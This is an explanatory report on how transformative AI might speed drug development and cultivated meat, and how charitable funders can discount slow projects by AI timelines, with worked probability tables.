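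AI can also help run trials, for example by finding eligible patients or choosing which hospitals should take part. OpenAI cites an estimate that such tools could shorten the clinical phases by more than 20%, or about a year and a half.

Only 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I reach approval. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, even though the tools for reading DNA improved about a billionfold. That history is a reason to doubt that even a very good new laboratory tool will be enough.

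### A century of biology in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) rejects this view of AI. He imagines AI doing a biologist's whole job, including inventing methods and directing experiments, and predicts that it could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

Amodei counts from the arrival of "powerful AI", his term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He defines it by what it can do, and the definition is close to Karnofsky's PASTA. In February 2026 Amodei put the chance of such AI within ten years at 90%.

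Amodei starts from the claim that major discoveries, which come about once a year and are usually new tools or techniques, drive more than half of all progress in biology. CRISPR, for example, is a gene-editing method that uses part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Amodei takes the delay as a sign that biology was short of people who could make the connection. The same few researchers also tend to make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.

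If hundreds of these discoveries are waiting, and most don't depend on one another, many AI biologists could pursue them at once. Amodei guesses that this would speed up discovery at least tenfold. He thinks a hundredfold speedup may be possible, but is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into a single year, because experiments take time and some can't begin until others have finished.

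The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight. A biologist in 1990 knew thousands of odd facts about bacteria and could not tell which one would matter. Millions of AI biologists could investigate far more of these facts, but they would need laboratories to test their ideas.

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so only a very large study can show whether patients are better off. Drugs with large effects get through faster, and he points out that regulators approved the first mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. He therefore thinks a very good drug could realistically go through the whole process in about a year, and he allows for a few attempts.

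The prediction depends heavily on how long each attempt takes. If an attempt takes one year, researchers can go through several rounds in a decade of learning what happens in people and improving the drug, but if it takes eight, they can complete only one. Laboratory biology might then advance by a century while doctors still prescribed much the same drugs.

COVID is also an unusually favourable precedent, because the virus was spreading so widely that a trial could count enough infections within months. That is impossible for a disease that develops over ten years. Amodei himself has said it took a year and a half to get the vaccine to everyone.

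### What a better drug does to a trial

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo objects that Amodei confuses the chance that a drug passes its trials with the time the trials take. She quotes him as saying in a February 2026 interview that trials might take one year. In the transcript published by the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast", and Patel then supposes that they take a year. The objection still applies to Amodei's essay, which does use the one-year figure.

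Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones until they break easily. Researchers can reproduce the disease in rats by removing their ovaries, and the rats predict the effect of a drug on women so well that 83.7% of Phase III trials succeed. The average for all diseases is 57.8%. Osteoporosis researchers therefore already have some of the predictive power that AI is supposed to bring. But fractures are rare, so a Phase III trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drugs for osteoporosis are still in late-stage development. (The cheap drugs that already exist may also put companies off.)

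However, a drug can be almost certain to pass its trials without having a large effect, and Amodei's argument is about large effects. Suppose that 1% of untreated patients break a bone each year. A three-year trial of a drug that prevents 30% of fractures needs about 9,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If the drug prevents 90% of fractures, the company needs only about 700 patients, or it could recruit 9,600 and have its answer in about three months.

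Amodei is right that a much better drug can make a trial much shorter, and osteoporosis is not a counterexample. But the three-month trial works only if the drug protects people almost immediately. A drug that slows ageing might do very little in the first year, even if it works well over thirty years.

Small trials are also worse at finding side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 4,800 people has a 99% chance of including at least one case, compared with 30% for a trial that gives it to 350. The large three-month trial avoids this problem but would miss any harm that takes years to appear.

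### Patients, data and money

Even for a short trial, it takes time to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, satisfy unclear regulations, and ship vials that have to stay cold. A more effective drug reduces this work if its trial needs fewer patients, but it doesn't make any one hospital work faster.

Teslo also questions where the much better drugs will come from. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from animals and from cells in dishes, which predict results in people imperfectly. To predict those results with near certainty, AI would need far more data from people, most of which has to come from early trials. Each round of improvement would then take at least as long as the trial that supplies the data. Amodei hopes that AI will build better animal and cell models, or simulations, so that researchers need fewer rounds. That could work eventually, but researchers would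 first have to check the new models against results in people, so the earliest drugs from TAI might be among the slowest to test.

Slow trials also discourage investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared research on blood cancers and solid tumours. The FDA bases about 92% of its approvals for blood cancers on early signs of benefit, which shortens trials, but only about half of its approvals for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money, and the study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Teslo therefore expects AI to help most with diseases in which doctors can measure an effect quickly, and less with ageing and other slow conditions.

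Despite their dispute, both sides think that regulation adds unnecessary delay. Amodei told Patel that he expects AI to discover drugs so fast that the approval process will get "jammed up", and he wants rules suited to drugs whose benefits are obvious. In the near term, companies expect a much smaller increase than the one he has in mind. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports survey figures suggesting that the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years.

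Teslo would like the United States to copy Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator has been notified. In informal interviews, people in the industry told her that Australian trials begin dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones.

They also both want more surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is something doctors can measure early, such as bone density, that reliably predicts a later benefit, such as fewer fractures. Amodei guesses that a reliable early measure of ageing may be the most important thing researchers need to extend human life.

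They disagree about how much AI can do to bring about such changes. Amodei expects it to find ways around most obstacles over time. Teslo points out that it took twelve years to have bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. The main obstacles were that companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit everyone, and the official procedure was long and unclear. AI could analyse shared data very quickly, but it can't make companies share it. A similar twelve-year effort that began in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2038, leaving three years of the window for any trials that relied on it.

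### Rentosertib's eleven years

According to Axios, no drug discovered by AI had won FDA approval by July 2026. One of the most advanced candidates is Insilico's rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

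Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019. It had a candidate drug within 18 months and began Phase I in under 30, according to OpenAI. In the Phase II trial that followed, 71 patients took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because each of the four groups had only about 18 patients. AJMC quotes the researchers calling for longer trials in a larger and more varied group of patients from around the world.

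A company would often run a bigger Phase II trial next. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico chose instead to go straight to Phase III in China. Insilico announced the trial in July 2026 and planned to enrol the first patient that September. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the rest of the company's plan.

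| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
| Following the last patients for a year and analysing the results | to December 2029 | 13 |
| Preparing the application | to March 2030 | 3 |
| The regulator's review | to September 2030 | 6 |

If everything goes to plan, rentosertib will have taken ten years and nine months from target to approval, instead of the usual 12 to 15 years. Nearly all the time saved comes before the first trial. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that AI greatly speeds up the laboratory work, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". From the start of Phase I to approval, the drug would take at least eight and a quarter years, about the same as the 8.3-year median for new drugs, even though Insilico skipped a trial.

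Recruitment is the longest step. The company expects to need about 50 hospitals, each enrolling an average of one patient every four months. The disease is uncommon, so an AI that searched medical records for suitable patients might help a good deal.

A more effective drug could shorten a trial like this one. When a trial compares averages, doubling the effect of the drug cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. Recruiting 80 patients at the same rate would take six and a half months instead of 26. The other steps would still take 22 months, so the total would fall from four years to a little under two and a half. Cutting it to one year would also require an earlier measure of success and a faster review.

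### More successes, but no faster

Rentosertib is a single drug. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a broader comparison. IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data, compared small drug companies' programmes that had verifiably used AI with those that had not. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, a much higher rate than the others. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well. Too few drugs had reached the end of Phase III to compare.

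This pattern fits how the companies used AI, which was mostly to design molecules for targets that biologists already knew. A better-designed molecule is more likely to be safe and to behave as expected in the body, which is most of what Phase I tests. Phase II is usually the first test of whether changing the target helps patients, and a well-designed molecule can still fail there if the idea about the disease is wrong. There were few AI programmes, though, and the companies that adopted AI early may have been better run in other ways.

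If the usual Phase I success rate is about 50%, raising it to 75% and changing nothing else would increase a drug's overall chance of approval from 7.9% to about 12%, but wouldn't shorten any of the trials. IQVIA found that total development times across the industry grew again in 2025, matching the longest of the past decade. Trials took longer, partly because of slow recruitment, and companies left longer gaps between them.

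A higher success rate can still shorten the wait for a drug that treats a given disease. Suppose that researchers try one drug at a time, because each failure teaches them what to change, and that an attempt takes five years on average. They should expect to need ten attempts, or fifty years, if 10% of attempts succeed, but only two attempts, or ten years, if 50% do. If ten companies started at the same time instead, the higher rate would raise the chance of at least one success from 65% to almost 100%, assuming the drugs didn't share the same flaw, but the first successful drug would arrive no sooner. Teslo's distinction between success and speed therefore matters most for diseases that many companies are already working on.

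### What the LEAP panel expects

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what share of US sales of recently approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that a quarter of the experts expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

Some of that gap may depend on what counts as discovery by AI. If every chemist uses AI, nearly every new drug might count, even if none arrives sooner or works better. The forecast is also weaker evidence about TAI than its date suggests. At the current pace, a drug approved in 2040 will have entered Phase I in about 2031 or 2032, so researchers will have to find it with the AI of the next five years or so.

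In LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast health itself, both if AI progress by 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median answers. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The experts expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. They expected life expectancy in the United States, now 79 years, to reach 85 by 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

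These forecasts are conditional on the state of AI in 2030, so a planner can't use them as the chance of a result given TAI by 2041. The slow scenario doesn't rule out faster progress later, so TAI could still arrive in 2038 under it. The forecasts also don't give the probability of rapid progress or isolate the effect of new drugs. Many panelists doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from the three infections, because people die of them mainly where health systems are weak and incomes are low. Several thought that AI could help more by reducing poverty. Amodei gives the similar example of polio, which still survives in a few places about fifty years after a vaccine became available.

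Amodei thinks that a compressed century of biology could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. The panel's experts, told to assume rapid AI progress by 2030, gave a median forecast of only 95 years for life expectancy in 2100. Either they don't believe that rapid progress leads to the AI he describes, or they think the obstacles outside the laboratory will last much longer than he expects.

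### Eight years of testing or three

An example with invented numbers shows how these obstacles affect a plan. Suppose that TAI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2033 and a 50% chance by the end of 2041, and that it finds a drug immediately. If testing takes eight years, TAI must arrive by the end of 2033 for the drug to be approved by the end of 2041, and the chance of that is 30%. If testing takes three years, TAI can arrive as late as the end of 2038, and the chance rises to about 43%, assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival from 2034 through 2041.

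The next table applies this to the earlier hypothetical drug, which has a 10% chance of approval by the end of 2041 without timely help from TAI. With that help, the chance is 50% in one column and 80% in the other, which might be the case if AI made drugs much more likely to pass their trials. The twelve-year row adds four years of discovery at today's speed.

| Time from TAI to approval | TAI arrives in time | Overall chance if TAI makes it 50% | Overall chance if TAI makes it 80% |
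|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| 8 years | 30% | 22% | 31% |
| 3 years | 43% | 27% | 40% |
| None | 50% | 30% | 45% |

With the eight-year path and a 50% chance, the overall chance is 22%. Cutting the testing time to three years raises it to 27%, while making success more likely instead raises it to 31%. On these numbers, drugs that pass their trials more often would be worth slightly more than faster trials, even though Teslo is right that they wouldn't shorten the trials. Doing both gives 40%, because with faster trials the higher success rate also helps if TAI arrives later.

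Three years might be realistic for a blood cancer, where doctors can see early whether a drug is working. That is much less realistic for osteoporosis without a surrogate endpoint. A drug against ageing could easily need more than fifteen years, in which case TAI can't help within the window. The table slightly understates the benefit of TAI that arrives late, since such TAI could still find patients for drugs already in trials. But unless testing speeds up, most of the new drugs a hospital can prescribe in 2041 will already be in trials by the end of 2033.

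## Cultivated meat, where factories, law and consumers set the pace

Some animal welfare advocates hope that AI will perfect cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells without slaughter. Much of the remaining research suits AI because the cells can double in about a day and, unlike some medical trials, the experiments don't have to wait years for patients' health to change. But AI has less influence over factories, food regulators, hostile legislatures and shoppers.

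### From a few cells to a burger

A company takes a small sample of cells from an animal and establishes from it a cell line, a population that keeps dividing in the laboratory. The best lines float freely in liquid, so they are easier to grow in large tanks. The liquid, called the medium, contains sugar, minerals, vitamins and amino acids, the building blocks of protein. It usually also contains growth factors, proteins that signal cells to divide or to become muscle or fat. Early producers relied on serum from the blood of unborn calves, which is expensive and varies from batch to batch. *AI and Cultivated Meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026), a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, reports that at least six companies now have approval for products grown without serum.

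The cells multiply in bioreactors, steel tanks that supply oxygen and keep out bacteria. Bacteria grow much faster than animal cells and would soon take over the tank. The result is a slurry that can go into nuggets, mince or pâté. A steak also needs an edible scaffold on which the cells line up as they do in real muscle.

### Why the cost studies disagree

Humbird (2021), in *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat*, concluded that cultured cells would probably cost too much to sell as food. *Entomoculture*, an assessment of meat from insect cells, gives his estimates as $37 a kilogram for a fed-batch process, in which operators feed the cells as they grow and then harvest the whole tank, and $51 a kilogram for perfusion, which continuously filters waste out of the tank.

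The causes of the high cost include slow cell growth, sterile equipment, expensive ingredients and waste. Growing cells produce ammonia, which slows their growth further. Humbird calculated that ordinary cells in a 20,000-litre tank would reach only 7 grams per litre before ammonia stopped them, so he assumed an improved cell line that could reach 110 grams per litre. In even larger tanks, carbon dioxide also builds up, and removing it by blowing gas through the liquid more forcefully may kill the cells.

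This limit on size raises capital costs. By Humbird's estimates, a 20,000-litre bioreactor costs about $1.5 million to install and a 1,000-litre one $774,000, so the larger tank costs a tenth as much per litre. Perfusion allows denser cultures, up to 195 grams per litre, but existing filters restrict it to tanks of about 2,000 litres.

Pasitka, Wissotsky and colleagues (2024) reached a much lower figure in *Empirical economic analysis shows cost-effective continuous manufacturing of cultivated chicken*. They filtered the culture continuously and grew up to 130 million chicken cells per millilitre. According to *Meating the moment*, they projected a cost of $6.20 a pound ($13.67 a kilogram) and were affiliated with Believer Meats, a company that hoped to sell the product.

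Humbird's figures are for pure cells, while the $13.67 is for a blend of cells and plant ingredients. If half of the blend were plant material costing $3 a kilogram (an invented figure), the cells would cost about $24 a kilogram, which is much closer to $37.

Most of the remaining gap comes from how much meat each tank can produce. SciTechDaily reports that the modelled chicken factory would make 2.14 million kilograms a year with a capacity of 50,000 litres, or 117 kilograms a day for every 1,000 litres. Elliot Swartz of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal products, expects about 2.25 kilograms a day from the same volume in 2036. Even if half of the product were plant material, the factory would have to produce about 26 times as much meat per litre as he expects.

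The evidence on ingredients is more favourable. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026) cites an analysis by Swartz's institute which found that suppliers sell amino acids for between a half and a tenth of what Humbird assumed. Companies also claim very cheap media, but the cost per kilogram of cells depends on how many litres are needed. At 20 litres per kilogram, a common working figure, the chicken study's medium, at $0.63 a litre, would add $12.60 a kilogram, and the $0.07 medium claimed by the company Clever Carnivore would add $1.40. Growth factors made up $3 of Humbird's $37, so gene-edited cells that need none would not close the gap by themselves.

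Believer Meats never tested its projection at full scale. According to Moulange and McAuliffe, the company won American approval and built a factory able to make 12,000 tonnes a year, but filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, allegedly owing $34 million for the building work. The bankruptcy shows how hard such factories are to finance, but is weaker evidence of what the meat would have cost.

### Expected costs in 2036

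The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, brought specialists together in May 2026 to discuss these disagreements. Its *Cultivated Meat Workshop* asked what a kilogram of pure chicken cells, weighed wet, would cost to produce at commercial scale by 2036. The eight public answers in The Unjournal's *Beliefs Elicitation Responses* (2026) were $1, $8, $10, $20, $25, $50, $60 and $100.

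Their median is $22.50, but several specialists gave ranges that don't overlap. Swartz's 80% interval runs from $18 to $40. Stefano Lattanzi, who runs the Italian company Bruno Cell, gave $80 to $200, and Andrew Stout of Tufts University gave $4 to $12. Matt McNulty, also of Tufts, answered $10, with a range of $2 to $100, and said this was largely based on "vibes".

Stout's estimate of $8 a kilogram is too low on his own assumptions. He assumes that a company harvests half the tank each day, but his formula uses a full tank. Correcting this raises the cost of the medium from about $3.80 to $7.40 a kilogram. He doubles that figure to cover everything else, so his total should be about $15. The correction doesn't change the group's median.

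Swartz's answers also suggest how much AI could save by improving the recipe. The medium accounts for $8 of his $25 per kilogram, and growth factors for $1. If AI made both free, a kilogram would still cost $16.

For the world's large plants, the community forecasts in Metaculus' *Average production cost of cultured chicken* are $75 a kilogram at the end of 2031 and $15.50 at the end of 2051. If the cost fell by the same percentage each year between those dates, it would be about $51 in 2036 and $34 in 2041. Industry experts told Moulange and McAuliffe that cultivated meat must at least match the price of conventional meat to succeed, so on these forecasts it would probably still be a luxury in 2041.

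### Where AI helps and where it doesn't

Moulange and McAuliffe reviewed the AI tools available in April 2026, interviewed five specialists and judged how far AI could ease each of the industry's bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | Is AI helping now? | Could it help within five years? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing cell lines and media | Partially | Yes |
| Making the science work in large tanks | Partially | Yes |
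| Matching the taste and texture of meat | No | Yes |
| Producing at a profit | Partially | Partially |
| Cost of factories and equipment | No | Unclear, probably not |
| Regulators' capacity and speed | Partially | Partially |
| Political bans | No | Probably not |
| Consumers' attitudes | No | Unclear |
| Funding | No | Unclear, probably not |

AI helps most where researchers must search many possibilities and can measure the result. A company may want to test 1,000 media but have money for only 100 experiments, and AI can pick the 100 most informative ones. Hoxton Farms, which grows animal fat, uses a model that estimates cell density from images, so its staff don't have to stain the cells. Gourmey, a French company now part of Parima, worked with the software company DeepLife on a "digital twin", a simulation of bird cells that lets researchers test changes before running real tanks.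 *Nutritional, Ethical and Ecological Aspects of Cultured Meat* says that a medium costing about 20 cents a litre would allow production at $3.43 a pound, or $7.56 a kilogram. Most such figures come from companies and investors with a reason to sound optimistic.

Few companies have reported using AI in these ways, mainly because AI has little data to learn from. It is expensive to measure how a recipe changes the taste of meat, or how cells behave in tanks of different sizes. Companies that have such data keep it secret, so newcomers may repeat their mistakes.

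Factories are a harder problem for AI. One analysis found that supplying 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's current bioreactor capacity, unless cells became more productive. Some companies have cut equipment costs. The British company Meatly, for example, tested a 320-litre bioreactor that cost £12,500 instead of the usual £250,000. But these savings seem to have come from engineers choosing different materials and sterilisation methods, and Moulange and McAuliffe found no sign that AI was responsible.

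At a conference in March 2026, company leaders had to choose between fast regulatory approval, a 100,000-litre bioreactor and a very large drop in the cost of growth media. Most chose approval, which would bring in revenue and reassure investors. AI can help companies prepare their applications and help officials read them. Moulange and McAuliffe guess that if AI halved the time both tasks take, it would cut 6 to 12 months from a process that takes two and a half years.

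Each approval also usually covers one product made in one way. A company that changes its cells or growth medium may need a new review, so frequent improvements from AI could be slow to reach shops. Companies might have to submit several improvements together.

Bans are a separate obstacle, because they stop sales even of products that regulators consider safe. Italy, Hungary and eight American states, which together have well over 100 million people, have banned the sale of cultivated meat. A federal appeals court has ruled that inspection law does not override Florida's ban, and Protein Report expects the ruling to encourage other states to pass bans (*Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge*, 2026). AI could help campaigners against the bans identify persuadable legislators, but meat producers can use the same tools.

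Nobody yet knows how many people would buy cultivated meat regularly. Surveys may exaggerate demand for alternatives. In one study, meat-free meals made up 59% of hypothetical choices but only 36% of actual sales. Among Americans unlikely to try cultivated meat, 37% said they preferred conventional meat and 36% said cultivated meat wasn't natural. Better AI could improve the taste without changing either opinion. But tasters in another experiment rated an ordinary burger more highly when they thought it was cultivated, so some people who dislike the idea may change their minds after tasting it.

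Funding for cultivated meat fell from at least $1 billion in 2021 to about $75 million in 2025, and AI companies now attract roughly half of the world's venture capital. The industry has still kept advancing. Food Ingredients First's *A very good time to invest* (2026) reports that Parima made more than two tonnes of product in April 2026 with the Australian company Vow, and can now send food manufacturers 50-kilogram samples.

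Moulange and McAuliffe stopped at five years because over any longer period TAI becomes too likely to ignore, and they have no firm view of how it would affect the industry. All their judgements about the next five years assume that neither AGI nor TAI arrives. That assumption may fail even within five years, since Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work is November 2028. The study is therefore a good guide to what present kinds of AI can do for cultivated meat, but it doesn't forecast the state of the industry in 2041.

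### Seven conditions for AGI to be enough

Some researchers who work on animal welfare have considered what would happen if AGI did arrive. They use the term for AI that works at the level of a competent professional or, at most, of the top 1%. They argue that such AI would "solve" cultivated meat only if seven conditions held:

1. The people or systems directing AGI give cultivated meat, or animal welfare, enough priority and resources.
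2. AGI solves the remaining scientific problems, such as growing whole cuts.
3. Manufacturers can expand production at an affordable cost.
4. Regulators work much faster, or approval is no longer necessary.
5. Governments reverse their bans.
6. Consumers accept cultivated meat and choose it.
7. All this happens together, and soon enough to help animals.

If a few governments or companies controlled AGI, work on cultivated meat would have to compete for access to it with work on cancer and national security. This would hardly be a problem if anyone could run AGI cheaply, because cultivated meat companies could use it themselves.

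Example probabilities show how quickly the odds can shrink: 95% for the science, 85% for manufacturing, 50% for faster approval, 40% for an end to political opposition and 70% for consumer acceptance. Multiplying them, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do in their forecast, gives 11%. Science and manufacturing alone would succeed 81% of the time, so nearly all the doubt comes from regulators, politicians and shoppers.

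The timing condition is probably the hardest to meet by the end of 2041. Suppose AGI solves the science in a year, approval takes two and a half years, and building a first factory that makes 10,000 tonnes a year takes another three. If capacity then doubles every year, it will take ten more years to reach 10 million tonnes a year, or roughly 3% of the world's meat. To meet the 2041 deadline, AGI would have had to arrive by mid-2025. If robots built factories fast enough to double capacity every six months, AGI could arrive as late as mid-2030.

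A delay could also make the problem bigger. If AGI made people richer before cultivated meat was widely available, they might eat more meat from animals, and farmers would build more farms to supply it.

### Would today's institutions survive AGI?

Critics of the argument say it assumes that AI will outperform most people at everything while regulators and voters carry on as before, which is itself a prediction and, in their view, an unrealistic one. They expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, and think that even without it, cheap copies of an AI that matched the top 1% of professionals could put almost everyone out of work and governments might change radically. A forecast based on how long food regulators take today would then be of little use.

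The argument's defenders concede that most of their conclusions fail if superintelligence comes soon after AGI, but they say institutions and tastes might still change slowly for a while. For example, people might insist that a human make the final decision about food safety, or want traditional food however rich they become. They aimed to describe the obstacles so that readers could apply their own views of AGI to them.

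The critics are right that nobody should assume by default that present institutions will survive. But removing a regulator would not necessarily help cultivated meat, because a government with superintelligent advisers could still ban it to please farmers. Some people in AI safety expect a more radical change, in which digital minds largely replace biological humans and have no use for meat, so farming would end for reasons unrelated to cultivated meat.

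Another objection is that the probabilities shouldn't simply be multiplied, because the conditions are related and governments can change their minds more than once. Better science, for example, makes manufacturing easier, and if campaigners had a 10% chance of overturning a ban each year, they would have a 65% chance of succeeding within ten years. Defenders of the argument reply that success in one area can also cause trouble in another, since a product that threatened farmers' incomes might provoke more bans, and that their percentages were only examples. The objection is strong enough to rule out using the 11% as a forecast, although each new attempt to overturn a ban uses up some of the time before 2041.

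A third group of critics expects low prices to defeat the bans eventually. They compare animal farming to coal and doubt that governments would forever protect an industry that costs more and pollutes more. Places that allowed cultivated meat would gain jobs and tax revenue, and large meat companies might switch sides if cultivated meat were cheaper and free of bird flu. In the European Union, a company with an approved product could also challenge national bans in court.

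Defenders answer that nobody knows how quickly economic pressure leads to political change, and that governments are adding restrictions. EU approval requires a vote of member states, and four or more countries with over 35% of the population can block it. Italy and Hungary already have bans, Romania has considered one, and France and Austria have joined Italy in raising concerns. Together, these five countries have about 37% of the EU's population. The critics may well be right about the long run, but if it took ten years for lower prices to bring about a ban's repeal, prices would have to fall by the end of 2031 for the repeal to come within the window.

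Institutions can matter more than the date of TAI. In 2022, a small panel of forecasters gave a 3% chance that producers would sell more than 10 million tonnes of cultivated meat a year by 2036, and 18% by 2051, assuming no TAI. Linear interpolation gives about 8% by 2041. The table combines that estimate with invented chances of reaching the same output if TAI arrives, before allowing for any lag.

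| Chance of 10 million tonnes given TAI | Overall chance if p is 40% | Overall chance if p is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (institutions and tastes persist) | 9% | 10% |
| 70% (AI removes most obstacles) | 33% | 45% |

A planner who expects institutions to persist therefore learns almost nothing from a better forecast of TAI. The panel had only six members, and they disagreed widely. Its critics think it was too pessimistic, but a higher figure for the world without TAI would make the date of TAI matter even less in the first row.

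### AI would make farmed animals cheaper too

AI could also cut the cost of raising animals. Breeders could use it to understand genetics better, and robots could do more of the work on farms. The meat company Cargill already uses cameras and AI to find meat that its processing lines leave on the bone. Conventional producers have far more data and money than the start-ups that hope to replace them.

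Moulange and McAuliffe suspect that AI still helps cultivated meat more than animal farming, because cultivated meat has more unsolved technical problems and farmers cannot escape the physical limits of raising live animals. The advantage probably differs between species. Cattle use much of their feed to move, keep warm and grow bones, so cultivated beef can avoid more waste. Shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed to gain a kilogram, which leaves cultivated shrimp little room to be cheaper.

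If TAI made everyone rich, a small price difference might not matter. Someone who could eat conventional meat for a year for $10, or cultivated meat for $10.25, would choose the one they preferred, so cultivated meat would have to win on taste, health or ethics. Wealth might also help animals by making it easier for people to pay for better conditions on farms.

### What each view implies for a funder

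Moulange and McAuliffe recommend two kinds of work whatever a funder thinks about AI. One is to prevent further bans, because companies cannot sell their products where they are banned. The other is to measure what people buy once products are on sale, and whether they eat less conventional meat as a result. Beyond that, the best use of money depends on which obstacle the funder expects to last.

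| What the funder expects | What to fund first |
|---|---|
| AI improves gradually and costs remain the main obstacle | Open data on cells, media and large tanks |
| AI solves the science, but governments change slowly | Work against bans, and more capacity for regulators |
| Cheap products arrive, but people may refuse them | Research on real purchases, and work with religious authorities |
| Superintelligence soon remakes institutions | Little now; save the money, or try to influence AI itself |

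Several specialists told Moulange and McAuliffe that the modelling would often be simple if open data existed, so a funder should pay for measurements before new AI models. The measurements need to come from commercial-scale equipment, and even then they may not apply to another company's process. Open data is a worse investment for someone who expects AGI within a few years, since AGI might run its own experiments or need much less data.

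FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) lists halal compliance among the main remaining obstacles, along with safety and trust. In May 2025 a leading body of Islamic scholars accepted cultivated meat under certain conditions, but current production methods don't meet them. Up to two billion people might avoid the product for that reason, even if it were cheap and legal.

Participants in the Unjournal's workshop disagreed about whether $100,000 spent on cultivated meat would do more for animals than the same amount spent on alternatives such as campaigns for cage-free eggs. Lattanzi put the chance at 92%, while an anonymous respondent from the industry put it at 15% and said the sum was too small to make a difference. Most participants expected the technology to succeed eventually, so they disagreed largely about when it would succeed and whether money given now would speed it up.

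A funder who expects AI to do the research soon has good reason to wait before paying for more of it. Delaying work against bans is riskier. The European Food Safety Authority could publish its first opinion on a cultivated meat product, Parima's duck, in early 2027. If the opinion is favourable, member states will vote on whether to allow the product, probably before anyone knows whether AI has made it cheap.

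## How charitable funders adjust spending to AI forecasts

Most charitable funders must choose between projects that help within months, such as handing out mosquito nets, and projects that can take a decade, such as changing a law or founding a research field. The slow projects often do more good in the end, but transformative AI might arrive first and undo or replace what they achieve. A funder choosing between research on cultivated meat and work against bans on it faces a version of this problem.

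Some large funders now take AI forecasts into account. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the funder would give $1 billion, instead of the planned $175 million, to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Its main reason was that it expects other donors to give far more to similar programmes in future, so it can save lives more cheaply now. A secondary reason was that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that fewer people need help, so a fixed sum would do more good if spent sooner. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) attributes the evaluator's own growth to a larger research team, bigger grants and cuts in foreign aid, and doesn't mention AI timelines.

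### The timeline discount

Suppose a project will produce a benefit in year t, but only if TAI hasn't arrived by then. TAI might cause a catastrophe, cure the disease that the project aims to prevent, or put the company that made a promise out of business. In any of these cases, the funder should multiply the benefit by the chance that TAI has not yet come:

expected value = benefit in year t × P(no TAI by year t)

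The table compares two projects that cost the same. One pays off in 2 years, at the end of 2028, and the other in 12 years, at the end of 2038. A funder with an early timeline has a median date for TAI of the end of 2031, and one with a late timeline has a median of the end of 2045, as used in earlier examples. The table assumes a constant yearly chance of TAI.

| Timeline | No TAI by the end of 2028 | No TAI by the end of 2038 | Slow project wins if it does more than |
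|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 76% | 19% | 4.0 times as much good |
| Late | 93% | 65% | 1.4 times as much good |
| Half weight on each | 84% | 42% | 2.0 times as much good |

For the first two rows, the break-even multiple is 2^(10/m), where 10 is the gap between the projects in years and m is the number of years until the median. A funder who is unsure which timeline is right should average the chances, as in the third row. Averaging the two multiples instead would give 2.7, and the funder would reject some slow projects worth funding.

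The discount hardly affects the choice between projects that all pay off soon. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone who works for a mosquito-net charity says that AGI timelines make no difference to the job. The discount affects climate projects much more, because cutting emissions today prevents damage for many decades. If TAI could by 2051 remove carbon dioxide cheaply or protect people from the effects of warming, preventing damage in that year would keep 40% of its value on the late timeline and only 3% on the early one.

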